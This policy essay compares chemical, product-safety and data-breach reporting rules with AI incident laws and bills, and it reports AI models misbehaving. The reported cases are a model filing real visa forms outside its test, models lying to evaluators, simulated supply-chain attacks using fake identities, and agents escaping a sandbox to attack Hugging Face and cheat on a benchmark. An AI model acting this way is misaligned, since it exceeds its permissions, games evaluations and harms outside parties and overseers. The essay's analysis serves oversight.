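For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever they learn something significant about a released model. A reporting duty that ended on release day would not cover these discoveries. But the developer can report the water engineer's finding only if it hears about it. If the duty continues after release, legislators have to decide whether an email from a stranger triggers it, and whether the company that did the fine-tuning has a duty of its own.

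### Alignment failures during real use

An alignment failure in real use is much more like a data breach than a discovered capability is. When Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications to the live State Department website, the submissions had dates, there was a record of what it had sent, and one identifiable organisation was affected. The department could check its systems and disregard the forms. Most of the breach notification process works here, because there is an event to describe and somebody who can respond to it.

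The AI developer still has more reason to stay silent than the retailer, because it is reporting something its own product did rather than a crime against itself. It also has more to report, since whatever led the model to look for the real website may affect its behaviour for every other customer. The developer therefore has to report both the event and, as far as it understands it, the underlying tendency.

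Some alignment failures affect nobody outside the laboratory. If a model lies to an evaluator in a simulated office, the developer learns something about the model but has no victim to notify, just as with a capability finding. A law that covers only events with effects outside the laboratory would exclude this kind of failure. Gailmard and colleagues propose a reporting system that would begin with a short list of severe events, including security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior", but the system is for models already in use.

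### The duty to report a dangerous chemical

Section 8(e) of the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. EPA's guidance allows 30 days. The requirement responded to a concern that manufacturers were slow to disclose dangers, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, whose example is vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers. A study in which rats develop tumours can be enough to require a report, even if nobody has fallen ill, much as a test result would be enough under a capability trigger.

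EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a page of answers to companies' questions, explains that companies must report even preliminary results. A company may not hold back a rat study because it doubts that the result applies to humans, and it may not weigh the chemical's usefulness against the risk when deciding whether to report. It reports the hazard and leaves the weighing to EPA. The same approach would work for AI capabilities that are both useful and dangerous.

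EPA also has a graded rule for poisons. If half the test animals die after swallowing less than 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the result no matter how few people encounter the chemical. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, it should consider exposure in deciding whether to report. Above 500, it need not report. An AI law could make the most dangerous capabilities reportable in any released model, and less dangerous ones reportable only if many people have access. EPA presumes exposure because the chemical is already on sale, so its reasoning doesn't extend to unreleased models. AI evaluators have no measure of danger as settled as a lethal dose.

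Section 8(e) does not require companies to look for hazards, though EPA warns that negligence and deliberate avoidance are no excuse. Independent laboratories have no duty to report, because that duty falls on the companies they work for. If an AI law copied this exemption and an outside researcher whom no developer had hired discovered a dangerous capability, nobody would have to report it, at least until the developer heard about it.

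Many companies ignored section 8(e) for years. Some told EPA that the very high penalties discouraged them from auditing their old studies, as EPA (1991) acknowledged when it launched a partial amnesty. Companies that searched their files and handed over what they found would pay fixed penalties up to an overall ceiling, and 123 companies took part. Of the 19,250 notices that EPA received between 1977 and November 2013, about 10,500 followed the amnesty, according to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*. Some of these were probably not legally required, since the cap on penalties gave companies a strong reason to submit anything doubtful. Even so, companies had evidently left thousands of studies unreported.

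### DuPont and PFOA

The best-known violation of section 8(e) concerns PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon. According to EPA (2004), DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers at its plant in Washington, West Virginia, in 1981, and learned that at least one had passed it to her fetus. By the mid-1980s, the company had detected the chemical in nearby public water supplies, and by 1991 it knew that the levels exceeded its own guideline for the community. The agency learned of this only in 2001, when a lawyer suing DuPont for local residents sent it copies of the company's documents.

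DuPont settled in December 2005, agreeing to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The company said in ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA* that it did so "without any admission of liability". Seven of the eight alleged violations came under section 8(e). The penalty was then the largest civil administrative penalty in EPA's history, according to EPA (2005).

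The penalty for withholding the 1981 blood data alone could have reached $183.8 million, at $25,000 a day, rising to $27,500 in 1997. Even if the whole $10.25 million was for that one violation, DuPont paid about $1,400 for each day it withheld the data.

*Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo by EPA's head of enforcement, explains why the agency settled for so much less. DuPont was ready to argue that the blood data merely confirmed animal studies it had already submitted. If a judge had accepted that the omission did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the agency's formula would have cut the maximum penalty to $6.1 million. Alternatively, a five-year limit on penalties might have reduced it to $16.6 million. EPA had also made its own rules on reporting contamination unclear while running the amnesty, and might have recovered nothing for the water data.

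An AI developer could likewise argue that a new test only confirmed what officials already knew from an earlier model, or that the agency's guidance was unclear. Legislators can limit such disputes by defining what counts as new information and by stating that the violation continues until the developer reports.

After the record penalty, DuPont paid another $3.3 million in 2010, according to the Center for Public Integrity, over 176 rat studies that it had not submitted on time, 57 of which were reportable. A DuPont spokesman said EPA had discovered during the first case that the company was applying the wrong criteria. DuPont may therefore have failed to report some studies because it misread the rule, which is a real danger with a phrase as vague as "substantial risk".

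### The duty to report a hazardous product

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report hazardous products. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *When do I need to report a hazardous product?*, a company must report immediately if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, contains a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. "Immediately" generally means within 24 hours, although a company that is truly uncertain may take a reasonable time to investigate.

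The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has tried to make early reports easier to file. Under one of its rules, a company should not wait for certainty before reporting, and its report may deny that the product is defective. A similar rule would let an AI developer report a single alarming test result even if it doubted the result.

Section 8(e) is the closer precedent for dangerous capabilities, while the defect rule in section 15(b) is closer to alignment failures. A chemical can be hazardous while doing exactly what its buyers want, and so can a model that is good at finding software flaws. A bicycle part that breaks in use is not working as intended, and neither is a model that takes actions nobody asked for.

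A company can wait years to report a dangerous product. Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal (2026) write in *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* that Shimano, a maker of bicycle parts, received thousands of warranty claims between 2013 and 2022 about cranksets coming apart during use, and dozens of complaints from seriously injured riders. Over the same period it changed the part's design or manufacture nine times. In March 2026 it agreed to pay $11.5 million for failing to report immediately. Regulators could look for similar evidence at an AI developer, since staff who have retrained a model several times to suppress a behaviour can hardly claim they hadn't noticed it.

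Nobody knows how many companies fail to report product hazards. The commission has published no equivalent of EPA's amnesty figures, so the evidence is limited to the companies it caught. It reached only two penalty settlements in the 2025 financial year, according to Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle* (2026), but the commission's leadership was in upheaval during that period, so the low number is weak evidence of how companies behaved. Some companies seem to offend repeatedly. In a complaint against Stanley Black & Decker over the safety guards on its saws, the Justice Department listed earlier late-reporting settlements from 1986, 1991, 1999, 2011 and 2015, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Files Complaint Against Stanley Black & Decker for Alleged Violations*.

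The Consumer Federation of America (2026) criticizes the cap on civil penalties, roughly $17 million for a related series of violations, as merely a cost of doing business for a large corporation. The consequences can be worse for a small one. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026), the appliance company Royal Sovereign paid a $16 million civil penalty, pleaded guilty to a crime, owed a further $8 million fine and closed for good. The largest AI developers would be in the large corporation's position.

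### What developers know and officials don't

The main argument for compulsory notice is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. A developer runs the first tests, and may run the only ones if the model is unreleased. If it finds something dangerous, it would bear much of the burden of disclosure, such as a delayed launch, while other people would bear most of the harm from silence, so it has a reason to say less than the public would want. Officials can't ask about a discovery they don't know exists.

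Gailmard and colleagues give the example of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had warned publicly that advanced AI could increase the risk of biological attacks. The company had not released the internal studies behind the warning, and officials could not easily have repeated them. The American government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, also found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended more transparency.

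Both groups recommend reporting mainly for harm that emerges once models are in use. But the argument that developers should report because they know more than outsiders is stronger for capabilities than for events. Staff at a water plant may notice if a model attacks it, and the news may get out. Before any attack, the only evidence that a model is capable of one may be test results on the developer's server.

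PFOA illustrates the harm that withholding data can do. In its complaint against DuPont, quoted in EWG's *EPA Finds DuPont Guilty Withholding Teflon Blood and Water Pollution Studies*, EPA wrote that its work on the chemical's risks "might have been more expeditious" if the company had submitted the blood data in 1981. EPA was not a neutral judge, and its claim was tentative. Still, DuPont had human data that the agency lacked for nearly twenty years, and a voluntary system would have given the company even less reason to share them.

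The argument has limits. Developers don't always know more, because customers and outside researchers sometimes find abilities they missed. A developer could also avoid having anything to report by not looking for dangerous capabilities. And if the duty were too broad, officials might receive a notice every time a test score rose and struggle to spot the serious findings. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of severe events for this reason, and a capability trigger would need to be just as selective.

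### Whether anyone could act on the notice

The strongest objection to requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities is that the officials who receive the reports may be unable to act on them. An official who learns that a model could help design a pathogen has no victim to warn and no stolen data to trace, and may have no legal power to restrict the model. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticizes SB 53 on related grounds, arguing that disclosure constrains companies only when the state backs it with enforcement and performance standards.

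The objection fails for the model that can attack water plants, because the software company can fix the flaws, and the plants can install the fix or disconnect vulnerable machines. These measures work best now, before anyone has been harmed. Acting quickly matters because another developer's model may soon find the same flaws.

A model that can help someone make a pathogen is a harder case, because nobody can quickly fix people's vulnerability to disease. The developer could still withhold the model or limit who uses it, officials could ask companies that make DNA to screen orders more strictly, and other developers could test their own models for the same ability. But if the developer has already published the weights, it can no longer limit access, and the other measures take time. The objection is strongest in this case, although a government would presumably still prefer to start preparing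 early.

Experience with chemicals supports both sides. In 2002, the year after the lawyer's documents reached EPA, DuPont agreed to provide clean water or treatment to people near its plant whose supply contained too much PFOA. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* says the agency's orders on drinking water there drew partly on information from the reporting case. Many companies also told EPA that the data they submitted had led them to warn workers, change labels or stop production, according to EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. Those are the companies' own accounts, and some might have taken the same steps without a duty to report.

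DuPont did report the dangers of GenX, the chemical it introduced to replace PFOA, sending EPA 16 notices between 2006 and 2013. EPA published its assessment, based largely on those notices, in October 2021. By then, GenX had got into the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). Two EPA scientists told The Intercept that notices went into a "black hole". The agency disputed this and said its staff review every one.

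EPA expects about 550 notices a year and estimates that each will take roughly seven hours of staff time. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, because few companies build frontier models, but seven hours would be too little to assess a model that might help someone make a weapon. The objection therefore holds for an office without enough experts or powers, but is much weaker if the office has both.

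EPA publishes the chemical risk notices it receives, a safeguard that AI notices would mostly lack. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting 'Critically Important' Chemical Risk Data* (2021) reported that the agency had almost stopped posting the notices, which businesses and campaigners used to make their own safety decisions. In 2019, The Intercept had searched EPA's database and found notices about 40 other chemicals related to PFOA. EPA resumed publication in 2022. An office that received confidential reports about AI models could neglect those reports for years without any journalist being able to find out.

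## Deciding what must be reported

Of the laws and bills compared so far, only H.R. 9477 would make a developer report a dangerous capability as soon as it found one. California, New York and Illinois mostly require a report only after an injury. The FRONTIER Act would also require reports of model thefts and losses of control that injure nobody. The EU requires one notice when a model becomes powerful enough to fall under its strictest rules, and further reports after serious incidents.

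### State laws that wait for an injury

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature defined as any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
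- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's amended law, as published by the State Senate, repeats this definition, and Illinois's SB 315 uses a similar one. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed.

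"Catastrophic risk" is also narrower than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The part about cyberattacks therefore doesn't cover a hacker who directs a model step by step.

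These conditions leave large gaps. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and has the model steal from banks unsupervised. If it takes $900 million, the developer does not have to report anything, because the loss is below $1 billion and nobody suffered bodily injury. The shoe retailer, by contrast, has to write to its customers once a thief has their card numbers, even if he hasn't spent anything. Stolen weights are the closest thing in AI to a stolen customer database, yet the state laws require much less of the company that lost them.

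SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider version of the definition, which counts a theft of weights if it leads to property damage, even if the model is not a frontier model. But this version only helps determine which employees the law protects, and does not expand what the developer must report.

New York's legislature originally passed a reporting trigger based on risk. Its 2025 bill covered any known critical harm and incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The version published by the New York State Senate defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the bill that December with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The change may make compliance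 easier for companies covered by both laws, but New York gave up the chance to learn about a stolen model before someone used it to injure people.

### Dropping the injury requirement

The July text of the FRONTIER Act starts from California's definition but removes the words about death and injury from the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. A developer would have to report the theft of its weights even if the thief never ran the model. The bill also adds help with cyber weapons to its definition of catastrophic risk.

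Removing the injury requirement makes the definition of "loss of control" much more important, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines the term. Anthropic's model filed visa applications on a live government website when it was supposed to be using a practice copy. It acted outside the test without permission, which sounds like a loss of control. But if staff could have switched the model off at any time, a lawyer could argue that they never lost control. A drafter could avoid this argument by listing observable facts, such as a model using a system its developer had not authorised, or continuing to act after being told to stop.

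The bill would also give officials some information about capabilities. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary of Commerce a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, usually every three months. California already requires such summaries, and New York will too, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a broader duty to report catastrophic risk "arising from their models, including internal use". The July text creates a channel for such reports but requires developers to use it only for the summaries about internal use.

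Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which must alert the Secretary of Commerce if it determines that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Taken literally, the definition would require the verifier to report every model that poses a catastrophic risk, because a risk can be present today even if any attack is years away. The sponsors presumably meant an attack that could happen soon, and the bill should say so.

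### Reporting the capability itself

H.R. 9477, a U.S. House bill, requires developers to report capabilities as well as events. They must report capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" cyberattacks on important software or critical infrastructure, at a scale, speed or sophistication that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. A similar clause covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, if the model gives people abilities they would not otherwise have.

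A third capability clause covers models that can speed up or automate the development of advanced AI. This capability is reportable if the developer knows or reasonably believes that it could have serious implications for national security or public safety. But the model must have demonstrated it "when unprompted", which almost defeats the clause's purpose, because developers normally tell their models what to research. A model that could do a whole laboratory's work on request would fall outside the clause, even though one that started a much smaller project by itself might fall within it.

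The bill would also require developers to report a wider range of events than the state laws do. A developer would have to report an attempted theft of weights if the thief had a credible prospect of getting them. It would also have to report behaviour indicating that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. Both kinds of attempt would be reportable even if they failed and hurt nobody.

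The bill covers near misses too, but only if something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. Suppose a model gives a user workable instructions for making a nerve agent, and the user turns out to be a curious student who deletes them. The developer would have to report this, but not if its filter had blocked the answer. Exempting blocked requests limits the number of reports, since a filter may block thousands of requests a day. It also means officials never learn about cases in which three safeguards failed and the last one worked.

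The near-miss clause is awkwardly worded. It applies to an "incident or harm" of a type described in the earlier clauses, but several of those clauses describe capabilities, which are neither. The main duty has the same problem. It begins when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred", a word that doesn't fit a capability, which may exist for months before anyone finds it. Writing "has occurred or has been discovered" would fix this.

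### The EU's two routes

Article 52 of the EU AI Act, already in force, is on paper a reporting requirement triggered by a model's capabilities. A company must notify the European Commission when its general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or when it learns that the model will have them. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, unless the company persuades the Commission that the model is an exception.

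In practice, the trigger is mostly computing power, because the Act presumes that a model above its computing threshold has such capabilities. A developer can predict when a model will pass that threshold. The Commission learns from the notice that a powerful model exists or soon will, but not necessarily that the model can attack a water plant. A developer that discovers such an ability a year later does not have to file a second notice under Article 52, because the model's legal status has not changed.

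Article 55 then requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as events that lead directly or indirectly to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or breaches of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including theft of its weights, so a developer that follows the Code must report a theft even if no one has been harmed.

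The Code also gives officials a less conspicuous way to learn about capability findings. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the systemic risks it has assessed, including its evaluation results. It must update the report if new information seriously undermines its reasons for considering those risks acceptable. This is close to a capability trigger, but the developer must first conclude that its earlier reasoning no longer holds.

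### The American order of 2023

For a short time, the United States had a reporting rule that did not depend on a triggering event. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production, to require information from developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

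In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to report this information every quarter. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule.

Regular reporting has two advantages over reporting only when a trigger is met. A developer that has to submit every relevant test result doesn't get to decide which ones are serious enough, and officials can see a capability growing before it becomes dangerous. But officials also receive many unremarkable results, and if reports are quarterly, a developer that makes an alarming discovery the day after filing could wait three months to disclose it. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring routine results each quarter and urgent ones immediately.

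### One serious test result under every law

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports the kind of finding that a capability trigger is meant for. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether a model could break in without human help. AISI says it had not planted a route for the model to find.

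Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

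No real company lost anything. This is how each text would treat the result:

| Law or bill | Report required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No injury, and the model did not deceive OpenAI |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, once in effect | No | Same as California |
| New York's bill as passed in 2025 | Probably not | The model did what the testers asked, so it is hard to identify an "incident" |
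| FRONTIER Act | No incident report | No theft, loss of control or deception; a summary of internal-use risks might mention the ability |
| H.R. 9477 | Yes, if the Secretary had designated OpenAI and the model | The result is evidence of a serious cyber capability |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | No new notice | The duty depends on the model's general power, not on this result |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | The test caused no serious incident |
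| EU Code of Practice | Probably, in the risk report | The result bears on whether the model's risks are acceptable |
| 2023 executive order | Probably, had it survived | It required the results of red-team tests |

Although AISI ran the test, H.R. 9477 would place the duty on OpenAI rather than AISI, so the bill would apply once OpenAI knew about the result.

OpenAI could still argue that the result does not meet the bill's standard. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. But the bill covers capabilities that "could" pose serious risks, so uncertainty about whether a real attack would succeed is a weak argument against reporting. The setup error matters more, and the sensible response would be to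 report the result, mention the error and repeat the test.

The AI Security Institute also ran its tests with cyber safeguards switched off, and it cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on. H.R. 9477 does not specify whether to judge a model with or without its safeguards. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI might close the account first. But a thief who copied the model's weights could probably remove the safeguards altogether.

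Drafters should therefore base the duty to report on what the model can do without safeguards, and have the developer describe the safeguards in the report, because officials need to know both. The 2023 order similarly defined the models it covered by their abilities, even if they came with safeguards against misuse.

The public learned about this capability without any of these rules. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch in November. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so California would have learned something by then. Before release, though, a less forthcoming developer could keep such a finding out of its public documents, and the state's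 incident rules would not require the developer to report it.

### What counts as material or serious

H.R. 9477 uses "materially" and "serious risks" without defining them. The missing definitions hardly matter for the two Astra models, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. It never solved Zero Energy, but it had the best result in an earlier comparison on The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a weakly defended company network, according to The Decoder. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for that attack.

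OpenAI could say that a competent hacker can already do everything Sol does. An official could reply that the bill also covers capabilities that "accelerate" attacks, and that many real companies are weakly defended. Both positions are reasonable, so a developer could decide in good faith not to report. When DuPont had to interpret a similarly vague phrase, it applied the wrong criteria to its rat studies.

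One solution is a law that makes developers report any model that crosses a threshold they have published themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI, for example, says a model reaches its Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Staff would already be checking whether models cross these thresholds, and they could hardly claim not to know what the thresholds meant.

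A developer that sets its own threshold could set it too high, or raise it when a model got close. SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would let the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include a minimum standard for thresholds. Without such a standard, the most careful developers would file the most reports because they would set the lowest thresholds.

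The law should also cover a developer that is unsure whether its model has a reportable capability. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out a Critical rating was useful, but H.R. 9477 would require a report only once a developer knew or reasonably believed that the model had a reportable capability, which is a higher bar than being unable to rule one out. A developer could spend months on further tests without forming that belief, while its staff used the model every day.

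### What to compare the model with

Legislators also have to decide what to compare a model's abilities with. The state laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can use the exclusion if the information is in a textbook, but not if it is available only from a rival's model.

The FRONTIER Act seems to use two standards for what counts as public. It repeats the state exclusion, but its clause on weapons covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". If anyone can download a rival model that gives the same help, that help is arguably publicly available under the weapons clause, even though the exclusion would not count the rival model as a public source.

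Whether the comparison includes models with downloadable weights matters because these models improve quickly. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on 70 cyber tasks and found that the best matched closed models from four to five months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If the comparison included downloadable models, a developer might not have to report a capability by June that another developer had to report in January. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent advances.

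Comparing each model with the developer's previous one can hide a gradual increase in risk. If the success rate at attacking networks rose by 10 points with each of seven releases, from 10 per cent to 80 per cent, each increase might look immaterial. SB 53's deception clause requires "materially increased" risk but does not specify the baseline.

A fixed comparison would be safer. The developer could assess how much further a novice would get with the model than with a search engine and ordinary software, ignoring other AI models. Eventually, every frontier model might have to be reported. Officials would then need a way to avoid receiving the same news repeatedly, but the rules on repeat reports are a better way to do that than pretending the danger has gone.

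### Behaviour that a test was designed to elicit

Evaluators sometimes set up situations where a model is likely to lie, to study how it lies. If developers had to report every lie, they would have a reason to run fewer of these tests. SB 53 therefore exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and New York's law and the FRONTIER Act have similar exemptions.

The exemption is too broad if it covers every test in which a model could misbehave. In 29.2 per cent of another set of AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). No real project was affected. A developer could describe any such test as designed to elicit an attack, even if the testers had only given the model a task and an opportunity.

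SB 53 would not cover this result even without the exemption, because its clause applies only to deception aimed at the developer, and fake identities in an open-source project are aimed at other people. This limit is hard to justify, because a model that deceives strangers to complete a task may be just as dangerous as one that deceives its developer.

H.R. 9477 has a better exemption. It applies only if the behaviour came solely from a test designed to elicit it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would do something similar in real use. A developer would therefore not have to report a lie that testers extracted from an unreleased model with a contrived script, unless it suggested that the model would also lie to customers.

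The last condition is hard to judge, since developers run these tests because they don't know how a model will behave in real use. The GDPR's record-keeping rule for unreported breaches would help here too, if developers had to log each result they considered exempt and why.

These exemptions should never apply to capabilities. If a model breaks into a network because testers told it to, it still has the ability to do so. H.R. 9477 correctly limits its exemption to the clause on evading oversight.

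### Reporting the same capability again

AISI's December result supported a rating that OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra. H.R. 9477 requires supplementary reports when "additional material information" becomes available. If OpenAI had reported the rating in November, it could have argued that the December result required no new report because it only confirmed the earlier evidence. DuPont was ready to make the same argument about its blood data.

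A new result can show that a danger has changed even when it confirms an ability that was already known. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break into Zero Energy, according to Constantin, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 23 attempts with the first model and 59 with the second. An official deciding how quickly companies need to improve their defences would want to know about this drop in time and cost.

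A workable rule would require a full report the first time a developer finds a dangerous capability in any of its models. It would then require a short update if a later model had the same capability, if the cost of an attack fell by half, if many more people gained access, or if a safeguard failed. GPT-6.2 Astra would need an update because an earlier model had the same capability and the cost of an attack has fallen by half. Less significant changes could go in a quarterly summary.

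### Fixed lists and agency rules

The speed of these changes is the best argument for letting an agency adjust the triggers. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed The Last Ones for the first time. By December, two models had beaten AISI's hardest network, which its chief executive had expected to remain unbeaten for much longer. If a legislature had written a particular test into a statute that spring, the law might have been outdated by winter.

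Of the three state laws, New York's leaves the most room for change. The state's new office within the Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking powers and may impose additional reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The office might therefore be able to add a capability trigger without a new statute, although a developer could argue in court that the legislature chose to cover incidents instead.

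California has less flexibility. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but the statute does not require it to review what counts as a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require more information in each report, but does not expressly let them add new kinds of incident. The Act would also stop states from imposing new reporting duties, so Congress would have to amend it if the list of incidents proved too short.

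H.R. 9477, by contrast, leaves the most to the Secretary of Commerce, who could require reports on any other capability or incident relating to serious harm to national security or public safety. The Secretary would also write the rules on which models and developers the law covered. Nobody would have to report anything until those rules were ready, so an administration that disliked the law could delay reporting by delaying the rules.

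The 2023 order shows this risk. The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose its rule, and a new president revoked the order before the department had finished. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order. The safest design would list the main capabilities in the statute and require companies to report them from a fixed date, using a computing threshold until the agency wrote a better one. The agency could then specify tests and add new dangers, but the basic duty would apply even if it did neither.

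### How wide the trigger should be

With a narrow trigger, developers know exactly what they must report, so they have less reason to ask their lawyers about every odd test result. Officials get a manageable number of reports, and government files hold less hazardous information. These are good reasons to begin with a short list, as Gailmard and colleagues recommended.

But the state laws exclude the wrong things. They require a report when the victims, the police and the press are likely to know already, and mostly leave out what only the developer knows. A report filed after a model has contributed to 50 deaths may help prevent the next attack, but it comes too late to prevent the first.

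A wider list could still produce few enough capability reports for a properly staffed office to read. If ten developers each released six models a year and tested every model for three dangerous abilities, they would file at most 180 initial reports, even if every model had all three. That is about a third of the number of chemical notices EPA expects in a year.

A flood of reports is more likely to come from H.R. 9477's clause on evading oversight, which does not require the behaviour to be serious. A model that quietly edits a software test so that its own code passes is arguably evading a safeguard. If a popular model handled 10 million tasks a day and did something like this in one of every 100,000, its developer would have 100 incidents to report each day. Most would be trivial, and an official reading them could easily miss one in which a model had tried to copy itself to another company's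 server.

A legislature could require developers to report both dangerous capabilities and alignment failures, but under different rules. Developers would individually report each finding of a capability on a short list, whether or not anyone had been harmed. They would also individually report any alignment failure that affected an outside system, continued after an order to stop, or involved an attempt to steal weights or disable monitoring. They would report all other alignment failures as a quarterly count with a few typical examples, so that officials could see whether such failures were becoming more common.

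## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident tested against the laws

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report this. If they had been in force, the FRONTIER Act probably would have required a report, and H.R. 9477 almost certainly would have required one, perhaps weeks before the attack.

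### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, staff switched off the filters that normally block hacking. They ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

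OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through an internal service, which they also used to leave one another messages, and went looking for answers at Hugging Face. Over the weekend of 11 July they ran code on its servers and took some private data. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

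No human had told the agents to attack anyone, and the attack did not improve their scores. Many of the agents already had the right answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating.

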